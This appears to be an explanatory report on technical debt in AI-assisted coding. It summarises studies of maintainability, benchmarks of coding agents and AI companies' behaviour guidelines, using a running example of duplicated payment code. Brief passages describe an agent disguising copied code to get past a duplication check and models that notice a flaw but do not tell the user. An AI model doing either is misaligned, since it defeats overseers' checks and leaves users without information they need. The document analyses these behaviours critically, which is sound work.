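Even with better tools, researchers would not know the size of the interest. They can check a repository's history to see whether a shortcut survived and how often people changed the code around it, which gives rough values for *p* and *n*. But to measure *d*, they have to time people making the same later change with and without the shortcut.

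## What happens when someone else has to change the code

Researchers usually judge maintainability from properties of the code, such as its complexity or the number of warnings it triggers, and seldom time people making later changes. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies and found both improvements and risks. It calls the evidence fragmented because the studies differ in their tasks, measures and methods. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies of AI-assisted programming had stopped when the first developer finished. Its own experiment passed the code on to a second developer.

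### A handover between developers

The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and used a small web application for finding recipes, with about 2,500 lines of Java code. In the first phase, developers added time as a search criterion, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, other developers took over these versions and added cost as another criterion. They all worked without AI and did not know the developers whose code they were changing. The time they took directly measures how hard the code was to change.

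The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and their own networks, and offered them a signed copy of a book by Dave Farley, a software author on the team. Of the 449 people who signed up, 151 submitted a working solution, and 95 per cent of those were professional developers.

In the first phase, the researchers let participants choose whether to use AI, because they thought some might ignore an instruction to use it or avoid it. This produced 39 solutions written with AI and 37 without. GitHub Copilot was the most common assistant, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The median developer with AI finished 30.7 per cent faster than the median developer without it. For habitual AI users, the paper gives estimated savings of both 56 and 60 per cent, based on a statistical model that adjusts for skill in Java. These savings are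 less certain than the results of the second phase, because participants chose how to work and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned developers to the inherited code. Forty people completed the task on code written with AI, and 35 on code written without it.

| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% range) |
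|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 37 minutes less (90 less to 38 more) |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.05 higher (0.03 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | None (1 point lower to 1 point higher) |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.10 lower (0.40 lower to 0.10 higher) |

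CodeHealth is a score from the analysis company CodeScene. A file without code smells scores 10, and each smell lowers the score. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so the experiment found no significant harm or benefit to the people who inherited AI-assisted code.

A second analysis, which accounted for the first developer's experience with AI, found one small benefit. When a habitual AI user had written the first version with an assistant, the code scored about 0.1 points higher on CodeHealth after the second developer had finished. The first developer's skill in Java made a larger difference (0.16 points).

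### How much harm the experiment could have missed

Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase and got 75. With that number, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference between the groups, but only 57 per cent for a medium one and 17 per cent for a small one.

The best estimate is that AI-assisted code saved the second developer 37 minutes, but the data are compatible with a delay of up to 38 minutes, about a fifth of the time the other group took. The copied routine in the payment example adds 45 minutes to each later change, just outside that range. A delay of 38 minutes on each of twenty changes would add up to almost 13 hours.

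Much of the uncertainty comes from how people worked. Nearly half of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. In the researchers' model, developers who took breaks needed more than two and a half times as long as those who did not, a much larger difference than AI could plausibly make. Participants also decided for themselves when their code was good enough. One reported spending less than five minutes on the actual code changes in the second phase, while another spent 13 hours and refactored much of the inherited code.

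The two groups had similar average scores but changed the code in different ways. Among those who inherited AI-assisted code, 55 per cent made an already complex routine worse, compared with 31 per cent in the other group, and 18 per cent introduced an overlong condition, compared with 3 per cent. The inherited search routine often already checked whether the user had entered a search text and a time, and the easiest way to add cost as a criterion was to attach a third check to the same condition. Developers who inherited code written without AI more often passed long lists of simple values between small routines, which CodeScene also counts as a smell. The form of the first version therefore influenced the second, but the effects roughly cancelled out in the overall score. The condition could keep growing if a fourth and fifth criterion were added, but the experiment ended after one handover.

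AI also affected the amount of code in a few cases. The median developer with AI added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median developer without it. But four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and nobody without AI added more than 660. The longest solution had 10,788 new lines, about nine-tenths of which were comments, tests and a large library for styling web pages. Borg and colleagues suspected that developers who inherited the largest solutions would feel less productive, but found no clear pattern of this. They still consider the volume of code a greater risk than the quality of individual files.

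### A small program and no deadline

A developer can read 2,500 lines in an afternoon and find every place that a change affects. In a large program, much of the extra work comes from not knowing what else exists. For example, a colleague applying a new tax rule may not know there is a second payment routine. The researchers kept the program small so that volunteers could learn it quickly, and they acknowledge that it could not test decisions about architecture or the long-term effects of debt. Eighteen participants said the work was simple, mostly referring to the second phase.

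The experiment also lacked the deadline pressure that leads developers to take many shortcuts. The suggested time was two to four hours, but participants could take as long as they liked and spread the work over several days. Some took more care than they might have in an ordinary job, and one wrote that the task felt like an assessment of someone hired to do the work. The results therefore apply to developers who use AI when they have time to do the job properly, and don't show what happens when someone asks an assistant for the quickest code that works.

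The tools have changed a lot since then. Most participants used assistants that answer questions in a chat window or complete code as the programmer types, so a person still had to fit the pieces together and probably read most of them. An agent that edits many files by itself leaves more of the design to the AI. The study of projects that adopted Cursor covers slightly later tools and found more warnings and greater complexity, but it did not time anyone making a specific change.

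Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score, and three of his co-authors work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software development. The team had published its plan as a registered report, which limits how much these commercial interests could affect the analysis. The results were also less favourable to AI than the companies might have hoped, since the team had expected AI assistance to make the code better for the next developer.

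### The case for leaving maintenance to agents

The second-phase developers in Borg's experiment worked without AI, but many future maintainers will use it. Some people conclude that technical debt will matter less, because an agent can search a whole program in minutes without getting tired. In the payment example, an agent given the new tax rule could search for every routine that calculates tax and correct both copies together.

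By the rule from the payment example, the copy would save the group time if agents cut the extra work per change, *d*, by more than half. The copy saves six hours, and the expected number of later changes is 16 (a 0.8 probability that the code survives, times twenty changes), so *d* would have to fall from 45 minutes to below 6/16 of an hour, or 22.5 minutes.

Agents have already done very large maintenance jobs. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described using agents to port 535,496 lines of it in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. A team would normally expect a port of that size to take far longer, and might decide not to attempt it.

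But porting suits agents unusually well. The old program is an exact specification of what the new one should do, and its tests can show whether the new one does it. A new tax rule changes what the program should do, and the old tests may not cover it. A fast port also doesn't show how easy the new code will be to change. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026), part of a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, remarks that reports of agents writing huge amounts of code rarely discuss requirements such as performance or security.

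### Agents that build on agents' code

If technical debt no longer mattered to agents, they would do as well on other agents' code as on people's code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method they call CodeThread. They started from benchmarks, collections of real issues from past software projects with tests that show whether a solution works.

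For each issue, the researchers took the program as it was before the issue was resolved and deleted the contents of the functions that the solution would have to change. They kept each function's name and inputs and asked an agent to write the missing code. They used the result only if it passed the tests for the old behaviour and still failed the tests for the issue. This gave them two versions of the program that behaved the same on these tests, one with the original human code and one with the agent's code. They then asked the agent to resolve the issue in each version and counted how often it succeeded.

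Patel and colleagues did this with four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They started with 1,377 issues from four benchmarks and compared the models on the issues that remained usable for all of them. The success rates below are averages across the models, calculated from the published results.

| Type of issue | Number of issues | Success on human code | Success on agent code |
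|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 210 | 56.5% | 52.5% |
| Adding a feature | 104 | 43.5% | 37.3% |
| Refactoring | 70 | 53.9% | 45.7% |
| Adding a feature and refactoring | 22 | 28.4% | 21.6% |
| All issues | 406 | 51.2% | 45.8% |

Agents did worse on agent code for every type of issue, and the gap was largest for refactoring. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with long changes to professional software. Claude did 6.2 points better on agent code in one benchmark, but that comparison included only 16 issues, so a single issue would change the result by about six points.

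The researchers ran each combination only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when the code hasn't changed. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In 454 cases, an agent resolved an issue in only one of the two versions, and 64 per cent of those successes were on the human code, whereas chance alone should produce about half.

Two features of the method may have put agent code at a disadvantage. The researchers left out any issue that an agent's rewritten function already happened to resolve, which removed some of the cases in which the agent's code was better than the original. The benchmarks also come from real projects, so the models may have seen the human code in training, which could have made that code easier for them to work with. These features could account for part of the gap, but the data do not show how much.

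Common measures of maintainability, such as complexity and length, mostly failed to explain why an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For example, an agent's routine might mask an error that would have stopped the original routine. If no existing test covers this case, both versions pass. A later feature that relies on the error will work in one version and fail in the other, even though the two routines would have similar complexity scores.

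The study measured how well agents can work on each other's code. It did not test whether human maintainers would have the same trouble, because that would have required a large number of developers.

### Agents that live with their own decisions

CodeThread tests one later change, but debt often does its harm over many. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) gives agents longer tasks. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of combining and testing changes frequently. Each of the 100 tasks pairs an old version of an open-source Python program with a version from, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. The agent's goal is to make the old version pass the later version's tests.

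Two agents, an architect and a programmer, work in rounds. The architect studies the failed tests and writes up to five requirements, and the programmer changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests again and the next round begins, up to a limit of twenty. Because the agents continue from their own earlier code, a poor decision in the second round can cause trouble in the tenth.

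After each round, the benchmark calculates how far the program has moved towards the target. Let *n*₀ be the number of tests that the old version passes, *n*\* the number that the target version passes and *n* the number that the agent's version passes now. The score for the round is

*a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀) if *n* is at least *n*₀, and

*a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / *n*₀ if *n* is smaller.

Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the target version passes 100. An agent whose code passes 90 tests has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. If only 60 tests pass after its changes, it scores −20/80, or −0.25. A score of 1 means the agent has closed the gap completely, and −1 means the program no longer passes any test.

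The overall result, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over all *N* rounds:

EvoScore = (*γa*₁ + *γ*²*a*₂ + … + *γ*ᴺ*a*ₙ) / (*γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*ᴺ),

where *a*ₙ is the score for the last round. If *γ* is 1, every round counts equally. If it is larger, later rounds count more. Take one agent that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three rounds and another that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With *γ* = 1 both get 0.6. With *γ* = 2 the first gets 0.51 and the second 0.69, because the second agent's program was in better condition at the end.

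Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies in early 2026. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 had improved the most. The Claude Opus models led throughout, and GLM-5 also did well. Most models fully completed fewer than half of the tasks, and most broke something that had worked before in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half.

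When the researchers gave later rounds more weight, models from OpenAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The researchers suggest that companies train their models with different priorities, but they have no evidence about how the models were trained. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

The researchers also compared the agents' successful solutions with the human ones. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code followed style rules, such as those on naming and line length, better than the human code did. But all 20 models did worse than the human developers on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account, and all 20 changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that models make the smallest change that satisfies the immediate task, while people write extra lines to improve the code's structure.

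The instructions to the agents make this conclusion doubtful. They limited the programmer to necessary changes, so its solutions may have been short more because it followed instructions than because it neglected structure. The human developers had no such restriction, and some of their changes over those months may have had nothing to do with the tests. The instructions also forbade the programmer to run any tests. In ordinary use, an agent can usually run them and fix what it has broken before anyone else sees the code. The high rate of breakage may therefore be weaker evidence of how agents maintain software with their usual tools.

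EvoScore also can't separate the quality of an agent's code from the agent's ability to cope with bad code. A very capable model might write messy code in every round and still pass the tests in the next. Separating the two would require having the same agent continue from different agents' code, which is closer to what Patel and colleagues did with a single change. The rising scores still support the case for leaving maintenance to agents, because they show that newer models do better on long tasks, whatever the reason.

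Scores from early 2026 may already be out of date because the models were improving quickly. The benchmark has also changed. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (October 2026) used a release with 226 tasks, so results on that version may not be comparable with those from March.

### What messy code costs an agent

CodeScene has also studied whether the smells its tool detects cause problems for AI. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) classifies Python files with a CodeHealth score of at least 9 as healthy and all others as unhealthy. AI changes broke the unhealthy files more often. If this holds generally, clean code helps agents as well as people, and a team that lets smells accumulate because it expects agents to do the maintenance makes those agents less reliable.

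CodeScene sells the score, so it would benefit if customers believed the result. Unhealthy files may also do more complicated things than healthy ones, so the AI might have broken them more often because the work was harder. If so, tidying them up would help less than the result suggests.

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared pairs of programs with the same architecture but different levels of cleanliness, and had agents work on both. A difference within a pair is therefore more likely to come from the cleanliness of the code than from what the program does. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

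SonarSource's own article, *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, covers 27 tasks. It reports that cleaner code did not determine whether an agent finished a task, but did reduce how much work the agent had to do. On some tasks, the agent read 40 per cent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. On a few, it used slightly more with the cleaner version. SonarSource concludes that clean code saves money on AI, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for cleaning code. Its finding that messy code did not stop agents from finishing their work is more believable because it goes against that interest.

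This fits Patel and colleagues' finding that measures of complexity and length did not explain their agents' failures, since static analysis detects similar properties. It fits less well with CodeScene's result. The studies used different tasks and criteria, so each result could be right for its own case. Together they suggest that untidy code mainly makes an agent's work more expensive, while hidden differences in behaviour are more likely to make it fail. A team could therefore fix every static analysis warning and still leave the more serious problem in place.

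### Who pays when agents do the work

The extra tokens are interest on the technical debt, and they replace extra hours of work. The future maintainer's team usually pays for the tokens, as it would have paid for the hours. In the copied payment code, for example, an agent might use tokens costing a few pence to find the second routine. If token prices keep falling, this part of the interest may become too small to matter.

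Failed attempts matter more because a person then has to take over. Suppose agents make all the later changes to the payment code, and the copy raises their failure rate by 5.5 percentage points, the average gap that Patel and colleagues found between agent and human code. (This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the effect of a deliberate shortcut.) If each failure takes a person four hours to fix, the copy adds an average of about 13 minutes to each change. The shortcut still saves the group time, because the break-even point is 22.5 minutes. If each failure takes a full eight-hour working day, the average rises to about 26 minutes and the shortcut no longer saves time. The result depends on how well the person who takes over still understands the code.

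Borg and colleagues use the term *cognitive debt* for mental effort that people save now by relying on AI and have to make up for later. They worry that if agents write and maintain most of a program, its developers may have only a shallow knowledge of it when they have to step in. The evidence for this is still indirect. The researchers cite an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity and remembered less of their own work. Essays are different from software, and developers have always had to maintain code they did not write. But a developer who inherits code from a colleague can often ask why it was written that way, whereas most of the developers Jahan and colleagues interviewed had difficulty recovering the reasons behind code that AI had written.

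In the open-source projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, people still made most of the changes to code that agents had written, up to the end of 2025. This may have changed since, but a developer who takes a shortcut today cannot be sure whether a person or an agent will make the next change. If she assumes it will be an agent and is wrong, her colleagues will do the extra work by hand.

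## What professional codes and developers' rules ask of an assistant

In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a written standard that applies to choices like the payment copy. The Code was written for current and aspiring software engineers, not AI assistants, but it shows what a conscientious human would owe in the assistant's place.

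### Disclosure and consent in the engineers' code

Under Clause 3.01, engineers must "strive for high quality, acceptable cost and a reasonable schedule", with no ranking among the three. They must make sure that the employer and the client understand and accept any significant trade-offs, and that users and the public can consider them. The clause therefore allows a shortcut if the people paying for the software know about it and agree.

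In the payment example, the developer would have to tell her manager that the copy will slow down later changes, and he would have to accept that. If an assistant warns only her, she still has to pass the warning on, and Austin's model of deadlines explains why she might not. For managers, clause 5.05 of the Code requires realistic estimates with an assessment of their uncertainty, and clause 5.12 forbids punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Austin's advice to give developers deadlines shorter than the best estimate is hard to reconcile with clause 5.05.

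Clause 3.01 does not require the consent of future maintainers, so the manager can accept the trade-off for the company without asking the colleagues who will lose nine hours to it.

Clause 3.11 does more for future maintainers because it requires adequate documentation, including "significant problems discovered and solutions adopted". A warning in a chat window reaches only the requester, whereas a comment in the copied routine that points to the original will still be there when the tax rule changes. Suppose such a comment takes a minute to type and cuts the extra work per change from 45 minutes to 30, because the colleague no longer has to discover that there are two routines. The expected interest then falls from 12 hours to 8, and the group's net loss from 6 hours to 2.

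Under clause 3.15, engineers should treat maintenance with the same professionalism as new development. The clause is less relevant here than it first appears, because it covers how the colleague applies the tax rule and only indirectly how the developer should have written the code the colleague inherits.

The words "maintainer" and "maintainability" do not appear in the Code. The principle on colleagues covers duties such as giving credit, reviewing work fairly and hearing complaints, but not leaving them code they can work with. Two other passages are closer to the subject. Under the preamble, engineers should consider how their decisions will affect "the least empowered", which describes a maintainer the company has not hired yet. Under clause 6.05, they should not promote their own interest at their employer's expense. By the earlier figures, the requester gains three hours from the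 copy while the company as a whole loses six, so she arguably breaches that clause if she hides the copy from her manager, unless meeting the deadline is worth more to the company than the lost hours.

The Code's drafters warned that it is not an algorithm and that its standards can conflict, in which case engineers have to use judgement.

### Who may give an assistant instructions

AI companies publish their own documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), and OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised substantially on 29 October 2026.

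Both companies name the parties whose instructions count. In Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, a summary of the longer document, these are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within what remains. ("Developer" here means a company or person who builds an application on the model. The programmer in the payment example is a user.)

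Future maintainers are on neither list. The colleague who has to apply the tax rule will be a user when he opens his own session with an assistant months later, but on the night before the release he is an outsider. If the web shop runs its own coding tool on one of these models, it could protect his interests sooner by adding a standing instruction not to duplicate payment logic. That instruction comes from an operator, so it carries more weight than a wish the assistant attributes to absent colleagues.

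OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models are supposed to follow the chain of command instead.

### What the requester leaves unsaid

People who ask for code rarely say that it should be easy to change. Anthropic wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. Professional programmers normally expect new code to fit the project it joins, so Claude could reasonably treat maintainability as one of those standards. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview.

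How much an unstated standard can guide the assistant depends on the wording of the request. If the developer asks only for working bank transfers by tomorrow, the assistant has to choose a design, and the standard can guide that choice. If she asks for a copy of the card routine, she has already chosen the design. Anthropic allows Claude to suggest another route to a goal but does not want it to do something other than what the user requested, so Claude should not quietly build a shared routine instead.

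*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes a similar passage from OpenAI's revised text on the tension between literal obedience and paternalism. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI says GPT should also consider what the user might want if she knew more, noticed consequences she had missed or had time to reflect. For example, GPT can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email and help her reflect. But it must not treat its forecast of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

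The same reasoning applies to the payment copy. The assistant may expect that the developer would choose the shared routine if she thought about the next twenty changes. Under OpenAI's text, that is a reason to mention those changes, but it doesn't permit the assistant to commit her evening to an eight-hour job. Infobae describes a milder version, in which GPT helps someone compare job offers and may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it says so and lets the person correct it. A coding assistant could likewise say that it has assumed the copy is temporary.

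### Concern first, then compliance

Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for the ways an AI's situation differs from a human's. The standards it lists for such a professional include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, staying within the scope of the task, and not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the person in charge. They also include flagging a course of action that seems mistaken or suboptimal while respecting that person's final decision.

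This is close to clause 3.01, except that the engineers' code requires acceptance from the employer and the client, while Claude's duty is usually complete once it has told the user.

Neither company's document has a section on maintainability, and the values and changes that OpenAI announced in October 2026 do not include it. Any duty to future maintainers therefore rests on more general rules, and each needs a further step before it applies to the payment copy.

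| Company | What the company states | What a reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude should flag a course of action that seems mistaken or suboptimal | The copy is suboptimal even though the deadline is real |
| Anthropic | Claude should attend to unstated standards | Maintainability is one of them |
| Anthropic | Claude should not harm third parties for a user | Extra work for a colleague is a harm |
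| OpenAI | GPT can raise consequences the user may have overlooked | Later maintenance work is such a consequence |
| OpenAI | GPT should control and communicate side effects | A second copy of the tax logic is a side effect |

The step about overlooked consequences is the easiest to accept, since the requester may not have thought about the tax rule. The step about harm is the hardest, because nine hours of tedious work, spread over several years among people who are paid for their time, is a small harm. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the company's aim as preventing *serious* harm to users or others. Debt in software that controls a medical device could cause harm that serious, but the payment copy does not.

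The copy probably doesn't count as a side effect either, because the term most naturally covers things an agent does on the way to its goal, such as deleting files or changing settings, and the copy is what the requester asked for. According to thezvi, OpenAI's rule on side effects used to be root-level, which users cannot override, but since October it has been user-level, which they can. A requester in a hurry may therefore tell GPT not to report side effects.

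These documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the revised guidelines.

### Root causes and small changes

Coding products come with more specific instructions. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, including the standing instructions the model receives with each task. In a 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to fix problems at the root cause where possible instead of applying surface-level patches, to keep its changes minimal and focused on the task, and to match the style of the existing code. OpenAI also told it to leave unrelated bugs alone, though it could mention them in its final message.

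Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models offers sample instructions that programmers can add to their prompts. One, meant to prevent code that merely passes the tests, tells the model to write a robust, maintainable and extendable solution. Another, meant to stop the model from doing too much, limits it to changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary. It tells the model not to tidy the code around a bug fix or build general-purpose helpers for a one-time operation. The guide therefore mentions maintainability by name, but only in optional text that a programmer has to add.

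Both companies revise these texts often, so the wording may have changed. Human programmers have long faced the conflict in these texts, and it arises twice in the history of the payment copy.

On the night before the release, an instruction to keep changes small favours the copy, which leaves the card routine untouched. The shared routine requires editing code that every card payment depends on, but an instruction to write maintainable code favours it. Advice about root causes doesn't help much, because nothing is broken yet.

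Months later, customers who pay by bank transfer are charged the wrong tax because a colleague corrected only one routine. The colleague asks an agent to fix it. The smallest change is to edit the tax calculation in the copy. But the root cause is that the calculation exists twice, and fixing that means merging the routines, which is refactoring that the colleague did not request. An agent that follows both instructions could reasonably make either change.

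Small changes also protect maintainers. A reviewer can check a ten-line fix properly, and DORA's researchers suspect that larger batches are one reason releases fail more often where people use AI more. An agent that merged the payment routines without being asked would give the colleague a large change to review during an urgent repair. But if every task is small and each agent leaves the structure as it found it, nobody ever merges the routines. This may have happened in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where the agents worked under a similar instruction.

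OpenAI's provision for unrelated bugs suggests that the agent can fix the tax calculation in both routines, leave them separate, and report in its final message that they duplicate each other and that merging them would prevent similar faults. The colleague can then decide whether to schedule the work, but he may not read the message when agents are producing thousands of lines a day.

### How absent maintainers can speak through the repository

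Current and future maintainers who are not in the conversation can leave instructions for a coding agent, most directly in an instruction file. AGENTS.md is an open format for this, a plain text file in the repository that lists the steps for building and testing the program and the conventions to follow. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. A maintainer of the web shop could write in either file that all payment methods must go through the shared routine.

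Such a file matters because both companies have their models treat text they come across as information, not instructions, to protect users from commands hidden in web pages and documents. A contribution guide written for human volunteers may therefore influence an agent without binding it. AGENTS.md has more authority because OpenAI's standing instructions told Codex to follow it. Under those instructions, a file deeper in the folder structure takes precedence over one higher up, and a direct request from the user takes precedence over both, so a developer who explicitly asks for a copy overrides the maintainer's rule.

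In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents real programming tasks with and without such an instruction file and checked the results with tests. The agents generally followed the instructions. For example, they used a tool far more when the file mentioned it. But files written by developers raised the success rate only slightly on average, and those written by AI slightly lowered it. Both kinds raised the cost of a task by roughly a fifth, partly because the agents explored and tested more.

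This is encouraging in one respect, since agents do seem to read what maintainers leave behind. However, it is much harder to see whether an agent has avoided needless duplication than whether it has used a named tool. The researchers judged success by tests, which both versions of the payment code would pass. The experiment does not show whether a rule about maintainability makes code easier to change.

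Many teams also leave such rules out. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. About 62 per cent explained how to build and run the program and 68 per cent described its architecture, but only about 15 per cent covered security, and the same share covered performance. Developers mostly use the files to get the current task done. Describing the architecture can still help a future maintainer, because an agent that knows about the shared payment routine is less likely to write another one by accident.

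Code ownership depends less on the agent's cooperation. On GitHub, a team can list who is responsible for each part of a program in a file called CODEOWNERS. GitHub then asks those people to review any change to their part, and the team can block the change until one of them approves it. This gives a present maintainer some of the power that absent ones lack. But it can also make copying shared code quicker than changing it. Extending the card routine would require approval from its owners, who may be unavailable, while putting a copy in a new folder that nobody owns would not.

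Automatic quality checks close part of that loophole because they apply to every folder. A team can have a static analysis tool inspect each change and block the merge if too much of the new code is duplicated. SonarQube's standard limit is 3 per cent of new lines. If the developer's change has 250 lines and the tool detects that 100 were copied from the card routine, the share is 40 per cent and the check fails. The duplication then needs attention that evening, instead of becoming a problem for the maintainer at the first tax change.

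A check of this kind catches only what its tool can measure. An agent told to get the change through could rename variables and reorder lines until the tool no longer recognised the copy. The maintainer would then be worse off than with an unaltered duplicate, because he could no longer find the copy with a search. Both companies' rules discourage this. Anthropic would rather Claude report that it cannot do a task as specified than subvert a safeguard, and thezvi notes that OpenAI has added a warning against circumventing restrictions indirectly.

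The developer herself may have the authority to switch the check off for one release. If she does it openly and notes her reason, she comes close to what clauses 3.01 and 3.11 require. Her manager can see the trade-off before he accepts it, and a colleague who opens the file months later will know that the copy was deliberate and where to find the original.

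## Whether an assistant should resist a request for speed

An assistant can resist a request for quick code without refusing to write it. In the payment example, the copy took two hours and the shared routine would have taken eight. The table lists six ways an assistant could respond that evening, with rough guesses at how much of the developer's time each would take.

| Response | In the payment example | Cost to the requester |
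|---|---|---|
| Write the more maintainable version when it takes little longer | Let the copy call the shop's existing tax calculation, if that is already a separate function | A few minutes |
| Name the cost in a sentence | Tell her that every tax change will now need two edits | Seconds of reading |
| Record the debt | Add a comment to the code, or an entry to the team's issue tracker (its list of outstanding work) | About a minute, and colleagues can see that she took a shortcut |
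| Propose a date for repayment | Suggest merging the routines next Tuesday | A minute, plus seven hours if she does the merging |
| Ask for confirmation | Wait until she chooses between the copy and the shared routine | A minute if she is at her desk, or the release if the agent is working overnight |
| Decline | Refuse to write the copy | The time to write it herself or find another assistant |

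Only declining overrides her decision, and it protects nobody if another assistant then writes the same copy.

Mentioning a shortcut's drawbacks takes little effort, but assistants do not always tell users about the problems they notice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested five models by adding plausible but wrong suggestions to users' requests. In simulated customer service conversations, three Gemini models usually recognised the problem in their written reasoning, but in 23 to 34 per cent of the conversations where they did, they never told the user. When simulated users kept insisting on the bad suggestion, the models stayed silent in 15 to 26 per cent of the conversations where they had recognised the problem. That fell to between 8 and 10 per cent when the researchers instructed the models to expect insistence and defend their reasoning. An assistant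 may be even less likely to speak up about a shortcut, because a shortcut works, whereas these suggestions were wrong.

Programmers have long recorded debt in comments that begin with "TODO" or "FIXME". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, and programmers record it for AI-generated code too. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 comments that mentioned both generative AI and a debt. In 17 of them, programmers had put off testing or validation.

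Such a comment does not ensure that anyone repays the debt. According to a review of earlier research in *FIXME* (2022), programmers in five large open-source projects eventually removed between 40.5 and 90.6 per cent of these comments. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) found that removed comments had lasted a median of more than 278 days. If the payment copy's twenty changes were spread evenly over three years, about five would fall within 278 days and require nearly four hours of extra work. The comment is still useful in the meantime, because the next person can learn from it that there are two routines. A repayment date could shorten the wait, but only if someone who controls the team's schedule agrees to it.

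### The case for resisting

In *Kudzu to Garden*, the programmer Kent Beck (2025) argues that assistants left to themselves soon use up a project's options, meaning the changes its code will easily allow later. He thinks they concentrate on features and neglect testing, design and tools. In *Features Versus Futures*, Beck (2026) recommends alternating between adding features and restoring the structure that makes later features possible. This advice is for developers and doesn't require an assistant to refuse anything. In his newsletter article *Genie Tarpit*, Beck writes that nobody yet knows how to get assistants to produce code that stays easy to change.

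He also points out there that a team can skimp on flexibility for a while without noticing much effect. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for maintainability, gives an example. In it, agents must extend a small addition function to new types of number in three steps. Of 23 combinations of agent and settings, 17 produced a separate copy of the function for each type instead of one general version. The copies passed all the tests, so a requester who checked only the results would not have noticed them. This is a good reason to tell the requester about a shortcut, but not to keep objecting once she knows about it and still wants it.

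Another argument is that the people who will do the extra work have not agreed to it. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) looked at logging, the messages that a program records so that people can trace faults. People made 72.5 per cent of the repairs to logging in code from agents, mostly in later commits and without having asked for a correction during review. The figure doesn't show how often they were repairing code they had requested themselves. The researchers call these people "silent janitors" and want reviewers to send code with faulty logging back to the agent.

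The best reply is that employees rarely consent to each piece of work. Their employer decides how to use their time, and can accept nine hours of extra maintenance to release on time. But it can only make that choice if someone there knows about the shortcut. The lack of consent is therefore a reason for the assistant to make the shortcut visible to the company, rather than to decide on the company's behalf.

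A third argument is that an assistant's habits affect every program it helps to write, while a developer who likes to copy code affects only the few she works on. If a habit adds ten minutes of later work to each of a million tasks, the total is about 167,000 hours. Agents do have distinct habits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents with human developers and found that no agent did best on all the measures. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor usually comment the code they add, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person has no comments. Claude Code also nests its code more deeply, although the choice of agent explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in nesting.

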